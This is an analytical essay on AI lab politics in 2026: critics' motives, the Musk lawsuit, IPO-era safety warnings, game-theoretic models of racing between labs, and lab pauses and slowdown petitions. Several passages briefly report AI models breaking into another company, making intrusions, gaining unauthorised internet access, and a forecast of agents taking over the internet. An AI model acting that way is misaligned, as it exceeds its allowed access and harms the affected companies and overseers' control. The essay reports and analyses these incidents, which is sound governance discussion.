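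Sharma's criticism of Anthropic takes up part of one sentence. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including within the company, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say what the pressures were or whether Anthropic had given in to them. Almost any employee of a fast-growing company could write the same, so the sentence is weak evidence of a specific failing. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* criticised departing staff who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X". But Sharma said in a footnote that he had set out his concerns in two internal documents, one of them on transparency and accountability, and that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

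Suchir Balaji made a much more specific charge. He left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years, having concluded that the company was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did society more harm than good, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). That October, he published his legal argument in *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024).

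Fair use is the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. Balaji thought none of these factors favoured ChatGPT. As evidence of harm to the market, he cited a study which found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. The study found no similar fall at Reddit. He also pointed out that OpenAI was paying some publishers for licences, so owners whose work it copied without one had lost a possible fee.

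In his most original argument, Balaji argued that ChatGPT takes a lot from its training data even though it rarely repeats a text word for word. He used information theory, in which the entropy of a text measures how unpredictable it is. If ordinary English has an entropy of 0.95 bits per character and a model's answer has only 0.19, the model had little freedom in what to write. Balaji's formula then attributes 1 − 0.19/0.95, or 80%, of the answer's information to the training data. For a handful of real ChatGPT answers, he estimated 73% to 94%, but acknowledged that this might be too high.

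Balaji's formula has a legal weakness. An answer can be predictable because thousands of sources state the same fact, and copyright doesn't protect facts. The formula measures how much a model depends on its training data as a whole, rather than how much it takes of any one author's expression.

OpenAI told Fortune that fair use protects its training on publicly available data. Judges have since given the labs some support, though for different reasons. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype's *Not that kind of transformation* (2025) objects that copyright law uses "transformative" more narrowly, for new work that relates back to the original. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta the same month, but thought that such copying would often be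 illegal. The law professor Lee (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that federal judges disagreed sharply. Authors Alliance reported that the main cases against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026, so Balaji's charge is unresolved.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders usually say they left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because of a dispute over safety. Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, found plenty of evidence for that explanation, but also a good deal of personal conflict. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises Hagey's account.

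Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, argued early on over whether the company might one day sell artificial general intelligence to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei found the idea unacceptable, but Brockman did not. Later they fought over the language models. Amodei was central to GPT-2 and GPT-3 and apparently tried to minimise Brockman's influence over them. He also felt repeatedly overlooked, for instance when his colleagues left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

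The safety explanation may still be true. People who disagree about something important often come to dislike each other, and someone who distrusts a colleague's judgement has a principled reason to keep that colleague away from a dangerous project. Amodei would have done the same things whether he was motivated by status or by principle, so outsiders can't tell from his conduct at OpenAI how much each mattered.

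The founders' interests have also changed since they left. In 2020 they gave up senior jobs at OpenAI to start a company with no product, when few people expected language models to become a huge business. Now they own a large part of OpenAI's main competitor, and Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly because people think it is more careful than OpenAI. According to Hagey, people at Anthropic compare OpenAI to the tobacco industry. Amodei has called Altman "mendacious" internally, and described Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political fund as "evil". He may be right about both men, but his present opinion of OpenAI deserves less weight than a similar opinion from someone who left and didn't start a company.

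### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it during its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission and enriching themselves.

Some of the best evidence about the founders' motives comes from emails of September 2017, which Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI helped to make public. The founders were discussing a for-profit company because they needed more money than donors would give. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, warned Musk that the proposed structure offered Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown how much it mattered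 to him. He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". In the same message, he told Altman that he and Brockman didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman.

Musk replied that the others could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. The exchange supports OpenAI's claim that Musk had been willing to consider a for-profit company when he might control it, but also Musk's claim that he was paying for a nonprofit and had told them so. Sutskever's worry about one person controlling advanced AI was almost purely a concern about concentrated power, and he raised it years before the founders had billions of dollars at stake.

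The trial, in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

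OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout that Musk was trying to slow down a rival, which he denied. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* comments that the timing of his filings did little to dispel the suspicion. He asked for the $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust, so he wasn't obviously after the money. But he also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, which would have badly hurt a competitor of his company xAI, whoever received the damages. xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of inducing an xAI engineer to steal trade secrets. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge found xAI hadn't shown this.

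Musk probably had a commercial motive, and he may also sincerely feel cheated, but neither is much evidence about OpenAI's conduct. The twelve former employees who tried to support his case in 2025 made much the same complaint about the nonprofit's loss of control, and they didn't own a rival lab. Musk's motives are therefore not enough reason to dismiss the complaint.

### Are the warnings marketing?

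Executives and researchers at both leading labs have warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. In 2026 they did so while the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Both companies announced preliminary filings in early June, while also publishing warnings about recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could direct a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Anthropic published its prospectus the following month.

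Critics who call the labs' warnings marketing mean different things by it. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), the academic Gary Marcus describes the labs' talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public that had turned against AI. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Others think the warnings raise the companies' valuations by making their products seem very powerful. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, complains that talk of distant threats draws attention away from today's surveillance, job losses and concentrated power.

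These theories don't fit together well, and a critic who relies on both can explain almost anything a lab says. A company trying to calm the public would avoid talking about extinction, while one trying to impress investors with its product's power might welcome the subject.

The valuation theory has some support. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, 19 November, after the company had raised a record $81.3 billion. Two months of headlines about human extinction hadn't frightened investors away. Staff also had money at stake. Dina's *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (2026) reported that they could sell 10% of their shares that day, and that the investment bank Needham set a target of $150 for a share that had been priced at $83. But Anthropic's rapidly growing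 revenue gave investors an ordinary reason to buy, and nobody has shown that the warnings added to demand.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the warnings are much older than the share sales. Since 2023, OpenAI has called for an international authority with the power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people took Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction for a blunder or fear marketing, although influential researchers had been giving similar figures for years. This history counts against the idea that the labs invented the danger, but it leaves open how they have used it, since a company can choose to repeat an old and sincere belief at a profitable moment.

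A prospectus is a better test, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted in September that Anthropic would describe the danger in the usual terms of regulation, reputation and liability.

The prediction was half right. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic did tell investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As expected, the company also warned that if its models developed too quickly for adequate safety measures, it could face regulatory intervention, reputational harm and damage to its business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or about 28%. SpaceX, which also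 makes AI models, used 38 pages out of more than 250, or about 15%.

Those 93 pages are weaker evidence than they may seem, because cautious lawyers list nearly every risk to protect a company from investors who might later say it hid the danger. But Anthropic repeated its warning in a document where exaggeration and concealment both carry legal risks. That is modest evidence of sincerity, and it fits poorly with the theory that the warnings exist only to impress people.

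Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence, left the company in October 2024. He said that warnings about AI "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", and hoped that people would take him more seriously outside it. According to Meyer, OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his new work. Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

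### What giving up shares can prove

Jacob Coxon, who accused both labs in September 2026 of gambling with people's lives, disputed the marketing charge. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. He told Axios that by leaving early he had given up anything he might gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Coxon's sacrifice is limited evidence of his motives. Nobody has said how many shares he was due, and a recent recruit would presumably have had far fewer than Anthropic's early staff. He also gave up shares he didn't yet own, which most people find easier than giving up what they already have. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

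Those OpenAI shares give only limited reason to doubt Coxon's motives. If his warning damages confidence in AI companies, his shares lose value, so he spoke against his interest. If the marketing theory is right and talk of doom raises valuations, he stood to gain. He could also gain if the warning hurt only Anthropic and OpenAI took its customers. But he was at least as hard on OpenAI, whose staff he accused of failing to take the stakes seriously, and a shareholder trying to help the company is unlikely to have said that.

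Daniel Kokotajlo risked more in 2024. When he left OpenAI that April, the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Kokotajlo's shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to forfeit them all. OpenAI dropped the threat in May after journalists exposed it, so he kept them. His refusal is still good evidence of his sincerity, because he expected to lose the shares when he made it.

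Kokotajlo was also prepared to lose the money specifically for the freedom to speak. In June he joined a group that went public with complaints about OpenAI (discussed in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Coxon would have lost the same Anthropic shares if he had resigned quietly, so his loss is mainly evidence that he wanted to leave, whereas Kokotajlo's choice is evidence of how much he valued being able to criticise OpenAI.

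Such a sacrifice shows that someone believes a forecast, but outsiders still have to judge whether it is sound. Staff who keep their shares may also be sincere. While working for Anthropic, Hubinger said publicly that AI might kill everyone, which presumably put his job and his standing with colleagues at some risk.

### How much a critic's word is worth

When a critic offers no proof, their motive affects how far to trust them, though it doesn't refute the charge. That trust should depend on how much more likely the critic would be to speak up if the charge were true than if it were false.

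Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has hidden a serious safety failure, and then a critic accuses the lab of hiding one. A critic with nothing to gain might make this accusation with probability 0.6 if it is true and, perhaps through an honest mistake, 0.2 if it is false. In 1,000 cases, half of them true, that critic would speak in 300 of the true cases and 100 of the false ones. Since 300 of the 400 accusations are true, hearing one should raise the reader's belief from 50% to 75%.

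A rival gains from the accusation whether or not it is true, and might make it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. That produces 450 true accusations and 350 false ones, so the reader's belief should rise only to about 56%. It would take between four and five such rivals, each speaking independently, to move the reader as far as one disinterested critic.

The same method gives less obvious results for other speakers. All the probabilities here are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

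| What the reader observes | Probability if the charge is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested critic speaks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| A rival speaks | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| A rival stays silent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| An employee speaks and expects to lose money by it | 0.2 | 0.02 | 91% |
| An employee speaks and expects to gain by it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |

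A rival's silence on a particular charge can be more informative than its accusations, because a competitor that attacks a lab at every opportunity may well have looked into the charge and found nothing.

The last two rows show why the marketing dispute matters so much. A warning from a lab's employee is about the best testimony available if such warnings cost employees money, but it deserves no more weight than a rival's if they make employees' shares more valuable. On the evidence so far, statements like Hubinger's are closer to the first case, since he admitted a weakness in his own employer's work. An executive's general talk about how powerful AI will soon become is much closer to the second.

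This arithmetic assumes that speakers are independent. Colleagues at one lab often aren't, so ten of them may add little more evidence than one. The arithmetic also applies only to claims about facts the speaker could know, such as Coxon's report that senior researchers privately express fear, much of which colleagues have confirmed. His forecast of what superintelligent systems will do is an argument, and readers can judge its steps without trusting him.

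Documents need little discounting for the motives of whoever releases them. If Sutskever's 2017 email is genuine, its contents are the same whether Musk, OpenAI or a stranger releases it. Those motives can still affect which documents the public sees, and an authentic email can mislead if the reply is missing. A lawsuit reduces that risk because each side can demand documents from the other and publish what its opponent left out.

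Many recent critics have offered little that anyone can check in this way. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credits Coxon for giving up his shares but complains that he produced no emails, screenshots or specific examples. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still considers it reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. Anthropic's reply to the resignation was also hard to check. A spokesperson told City AM, in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake, so readers should discount this claim by the same method.

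Some critics are vague because they have nothing specific to report, but Sharma says he has written the details down and can't share them. A lab has legitimate reasons to keep some papers secret, particularly those describing how to get around its safeguards. A paper on internal transparency and accountability seems much less dangerous to release, and Anthropic could let outsiders read it.

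## Does rivalry between labs cause the danger or limit it?

Honest, well-informed critics of the same lab can want opposite things. Those who fear losing control of AI tend to blame rivalry, because a lab that expects competitors to overtake it has a reason to skip precautions. Those who fear that a few labs will control access to AI want more competitors. A government that adds or removes a rival will disappoint one group, so it helps to work out when rivalry makes labs reckless and when it restrains them.

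### Why two labs might both race

Suppose two labs each decide whether to develop their next model carefully or quickly. Each lab cares about profit, influence and avoiding disaster, and an invented score sums up how much it likes each outcome. Lab A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

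If lab B is careful, lab A gets a payoff of 3 for being careful and 4 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the labs in its coverage of July's staff petition.

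Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because A would still gain by racing even if it knew for certain that B would be careful. A promise between them therefore needs a penalty for breaking it. Racing always gains a lab 1 point, so any penalty of more than 1 point would make being careful the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 2 points.

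But the score of 4 assumes that the winner of a race benefits from winning. A model that escapes control endangers the lab that built it along with everyone else, and a lab that believes this should value a reckless victory less. If the 4 drops to 2.5 and the other scores stay the same, A prefers care (3) to speed (2.5) when B is careful. When B goes fast, A still prefers to go fast, since 2 is more than 1. Each lab then wants to do whatever the other does, which game theorists call an assurance game.

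If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and speed is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Care is worth more only when *p* is above two-thirds.

In an assurance game, then, good evidence that other labs are cooperating can largely replace punishment. To provide it, Dario Amodei mainly proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders from groups such as METR who would have roughly an employee's access and could check that a lab keeps its safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this the key step for verifying any agreement on pace and commits Anthropic to it without waiting for other labs. In a prisoner's dilemma, the evaluators would also have to report to someone with the power to punish.

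Labs may disagree about how dangerous racing is. If lab A thinks it is dangerous and lab B thinks the danger is exaggerated, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. A single sceptical lab can therefore lead several worried ones to race. Labs that already want to be careful may only need a way to verify that the others are being careful too, but an agreement that covers the whole industry probably also needs penalties for labs that don't.

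### The effect of numbers

Suppose each lab stays careful with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay careful is 81% with two labs (0.9 × 0.9) and 59% with five. If one careless lab is enough to cause a disaster, adding labs makes a disaster more likely, even when each new lab is as careful as the others.

More labs can also undermine the trust that an assurance game depends on. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, a lab with one rival can be 90% confident that nobody else is racing, well above the two-thirds it needs to hold back itself. With four rivals, its confidence falls to 66%, just below that threshold, so it would choose to race even though no rival has become less trustworthy.

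Real labs watch one another and hire one another's staff, so their choices aren't independent. If good habits spread, this could raise the odds that they all stay careful, but one lab's decision to race could also lead the others to race.

### "Racing to the precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out a fuller version of this argument at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They imagined several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be powerful enough to transform the world. Their model has these parts:

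- **Number of teams**, *n*.
- **Capability**, *c*, which differs between teams and falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety level**, *s*, which each team chooses, from 0 (certain disaster if that team wins) to 1 (no risk).
- **Enmity**, *e*, or how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds AI safely. At 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it minds as much as it would a disaster.
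- **Information**, meaning whether teams know their own capability, everyone's or nobody's.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s*, its skill minus its precautions, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses a safety level of μ/(*n* × *e*), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ set to 1, the results are:

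| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

These percentages illustrate how the parts of the model interact, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows the true values of μ and *e*. Five hostile teams face an 80% chance of disaster when μ is 1 but only 20% when μ is 4, because the result then depends mostly on skill and a team gains less from skimping on safety. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula multiplies the two. On this account, the low opinion that Amodei and Altman have of each other adds to the danger.

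The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising the finding that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% once each team knows its own capability. The strongest possible team is as careful as before, but every weaker team now knows it is weak and takes more risk to compensate.

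Embedded evaluators would mainly provide information about a lab's safety practices, which they can report without telling competitors how good its next model is. A lab can more safely be careful if it knows its rivals are careful too, but learning that a rival is close behind tempts it to cut corners. OpenAI has proposed sharing something closer to this riskier kind of information. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, so that labs would have a common measure of progress. Shared limits on capability probably need a measure like this. Labs can already compare one another's released models, so the added danger would come mostly from scores for unreleased ones.

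The model has serious limits as a description of the labs in 2026. It has one finish line and one winner, whereas the leading labs release new models every few months and the lead keeps changing. According to an EA Forum article on AI races, the model fits any technology whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits, so it fits AI less well if several labs end up sharing them. The teams also choose only once, so they can't build a reputation or punish cheating. Commenters on the paper by Armstrong and colleagues also objected that the model has no government that could regulate the race, and that a team may need some kinds of safety just to make a product that works. If recursive self-improvement ever let one lab take a permanent lead, the assumption of a single winner would become much more realistic.

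### How rivals restrain one another

People who want more rivals can point out that a lone lab would have nobody to expose its failures. A competitor has the expertise to understand a failure and a reason to publicise it. Amodei, for example, featured the Hugging Face break-in prominently in his September essay. Disclosure by one lab can also prompt disclosure by another. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported its own models' intrusions after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

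Rivals also give unhappy staff somewhere to go. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes it can counteract commercial pressure to cut corners. He is describing his own strategy, so his account deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry where a few hundred researchers are very hard to replace.

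Amodei also admits a weakness in the argument, which is that a lab can do more to raise other labs' standards when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. The defence that a careful lab is better than a careless rival has the same weakness, because a careful lab at the frontier gives the others one more competitor to fear.

The evidence that customers restrain labs is weaker. Competition gives customers more of what they want, so it makes AI safer only when they want safety. They can leave a lab because it behaves badly or because they dislike its safeguards. In the dispute over data retention, customers pushed Anthropic to relax a rule meant to catch misuse. The new safeguards may work just as well, but those customers were mainly asking for privacy, not safety. The Pentagon, another customer, turned to OpenAI when Anthropic kept its limits on military use.

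Rivalry's clearest benefit is protection against one lab ruling alone. In OpenAI's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and they also call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI benefits from being seen as one competitor among several, but the argument doesn't rely on trusting OpenAI.

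Unlike the risk of an accident, the risk of a takeover can fall as the number of labs grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab's leaders would try to seize power if they could, and that a single lab with similar models and honest leaders is enough to stop them. With one lab, the chance of a successful attempt is 10%. With two, it is at most 1%, because both sets of leaders would have to be willing. With five, it is at most one in 100,000. These figures are invented too, and leaders at different labs might conspire, but they help explain why both groups of critics can reason correctly and still disagree, since each added lab might be the careless one that causes an accident or the honest one that prevents a takeover.

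### A single Western project

The extreme remedy for rivalry is to merge the leading labs into one project, perhaps modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined the idea for Forethought in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* and thought it would probably need substantial US government involvement.

They thought a single project would have advantages: it would end the race between Western labs and be easier to protect from spies, who would have fewer places to attack. They were much less sure how it would affect the race with China. If merging the labs sped up American work, the lead over China might grow large enough to relieve the pressure to hurry. But China might speed up its own programme in response, which could cancel the gain, and bureaucracy might slow the American project.

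Forethought found it very unclear whether centralising Western AI development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought described the work as a rough research note, and it predates the disputes of 2026. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic seems to support the guess. Directing the only supplier would give an official much more power than the already considerable power to threaten one of several, and engineers who objected would have no other frontier lab in the West to join.

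Given the probabilities above, a single project would be as safe as five separate labs if it had a 59% chance of staying careful. A project without Western competitors would have less reason to hurry, so that standard looks easy to meet. But outsiders would be poorly placed to notice if the project became careless, and a government racing China might press it to hurry anyway.

Forethought advised people to work on improving either arrangement, whether one project or several, instead of trying to bring about a single project. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* offers some support for this advice, because in it halving the hostility between labs reduces the danger as much as halving their number. Reducing hostility also leaves more labs to check one another. Altman seemed to have something like this in mind in September, when he called on the labs to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic,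 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down alone, which no lab would do if the labs were simply playing a prisoner's dilemma. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold, as did much other work on Astra. The company said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing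 power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI accepted delays while Anthropic, its closest competitor, carried on. Anthropic had not promised to do the same. On 14 August it said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The pause had several likely causes, and they favour different sides of the argument. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, which showed that racing can harm the lab that does it and moved the situation closer to an assurance game. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy had also committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI was rewriting that policy at the time, so the commitment may not bind it in the same way again. Staff pressure probably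 mattered too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Freedman's view is a judgement that would be hard to test, but it is the best support in this episode for the claim that competition for staff restrains a lab.

A critic of rivalry can fairly answer that OpenAI slowed down only after a serious incident, and only in part. The same is true of its next pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. Amodei and Altman had both publicly favoured slowing down by then, which gave OpenAI somewhat more reason to expect its rivals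 to be careful too. But the incident alone is enough to explain the pause.

OpenAI did not obviously lose its position because of the two pauses, since in November it still had one of the two highest-ranked models. This suggests that the score of 1 for the only careful lab is too low for a pause of a couple of weeks, though it may be about right for a pause of a year.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision of 30 November to postpone pretraining of its next model is harder to explain as a reaction to an accident, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the work by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included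 alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining does little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI, though it may be a lot for the company to give up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

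The estimate leaves out part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. Better security makes the next model harder to steal, and better alignment makes it less likely to misbehave, whether or not the timeline changes. The six weeks are therefore decent evidence that a lab in a close race will accept some disadvantage to be more careful, though they do little to show that one lab's restraint can slow the race.

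Parekh relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a chief executive who expects the market to punish any delay may be wrong.

Lifland expects more from another measure, which Anthropic adopted the same day as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on more capable ones. He estimates that if this continued while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Olle Häggström, a critic of the whole race, was not impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Claude might need six more generations after recursive self-improvement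 takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested that rule in the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers kept working with the best AI they were already allowed to use, which was only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time alone, a lab would have to hold back for much longer than its lead over its rivals, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to do so.

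## Would a coordinated slowdown protect the public or the leading labs?

A slowdown long enough to make AI much safer would probably have to cover several labs, because no lab has offered to hold back for a year while its rivals carry on. Safety critics mostly want an agreement to do this. Critics of concentrated power are more suspicious, because the strongest companies would decide, among themselves or with a government, how fast anyone may develop AI. Both could be right, since the same agreement could give alignment researchers more time and spare the leading labs a few years of serious competition.

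### What the petition asked for

The best-known request for a way to slow down is "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that lab staff published on 28 July 2026. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for a deliberate slowdown.

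The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. They also did not say what the tools would be, who would decide to use them or what would count as a reason to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the option of one later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this restraint was wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to act.

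The petition had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day. Both leading labs endorsed it. OpenAI said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. The petition was addressed to the government and committed no lab to anything, so the companies gave up little by endorsing it. Their endorsements also make signatures harder to interpret, because someone who signs alongside their chief executive isn't obviously dissenting. Yet the first-day signatories included Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, who had both resigned in protest by early October.

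Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, made an early estimate of how many staff had signed, which Mowshowitz reproduced. Trask counted names on the petition's website and divided by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

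The staff totals are rough because they rely on what people enter about themselves on LinkedIn. Google's is the least reliable, because the total of about 10,000 looks more like DeepMind alone, while the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. Over 90% of staff at each lab had not signed, but the petition was only a day old and many of them may not have seen it. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee.

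Nearly half the signatories came from Anthropic. This could be because the company recruits people who worry about AI, as its admirers would say, or because its chief executive wants the policy, as its critics would say. The count fits both explanations, but some signatories also gave their reasons.

### What 70 signatories wrote

The first-day copy that akrolsmir saved includes 70 public comments. In the table below, a comment counts under every motive it names, so some count twice. Comments that express only general unease about the speed of progress, without naming a harm or culprit, don't count under any motive.

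| Motive | What counts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harm or danger from AI, or a wish for it to be safe or stay under human control | 43 |
| Power | Concentrated power, or a view that labs, markets or one country should not decide alone | 11 |
| Competition | Rules or labs that shut out rivals | 1 |
| None of these | Calls for coordination, preparation or time, without one of these concerns | 23 |

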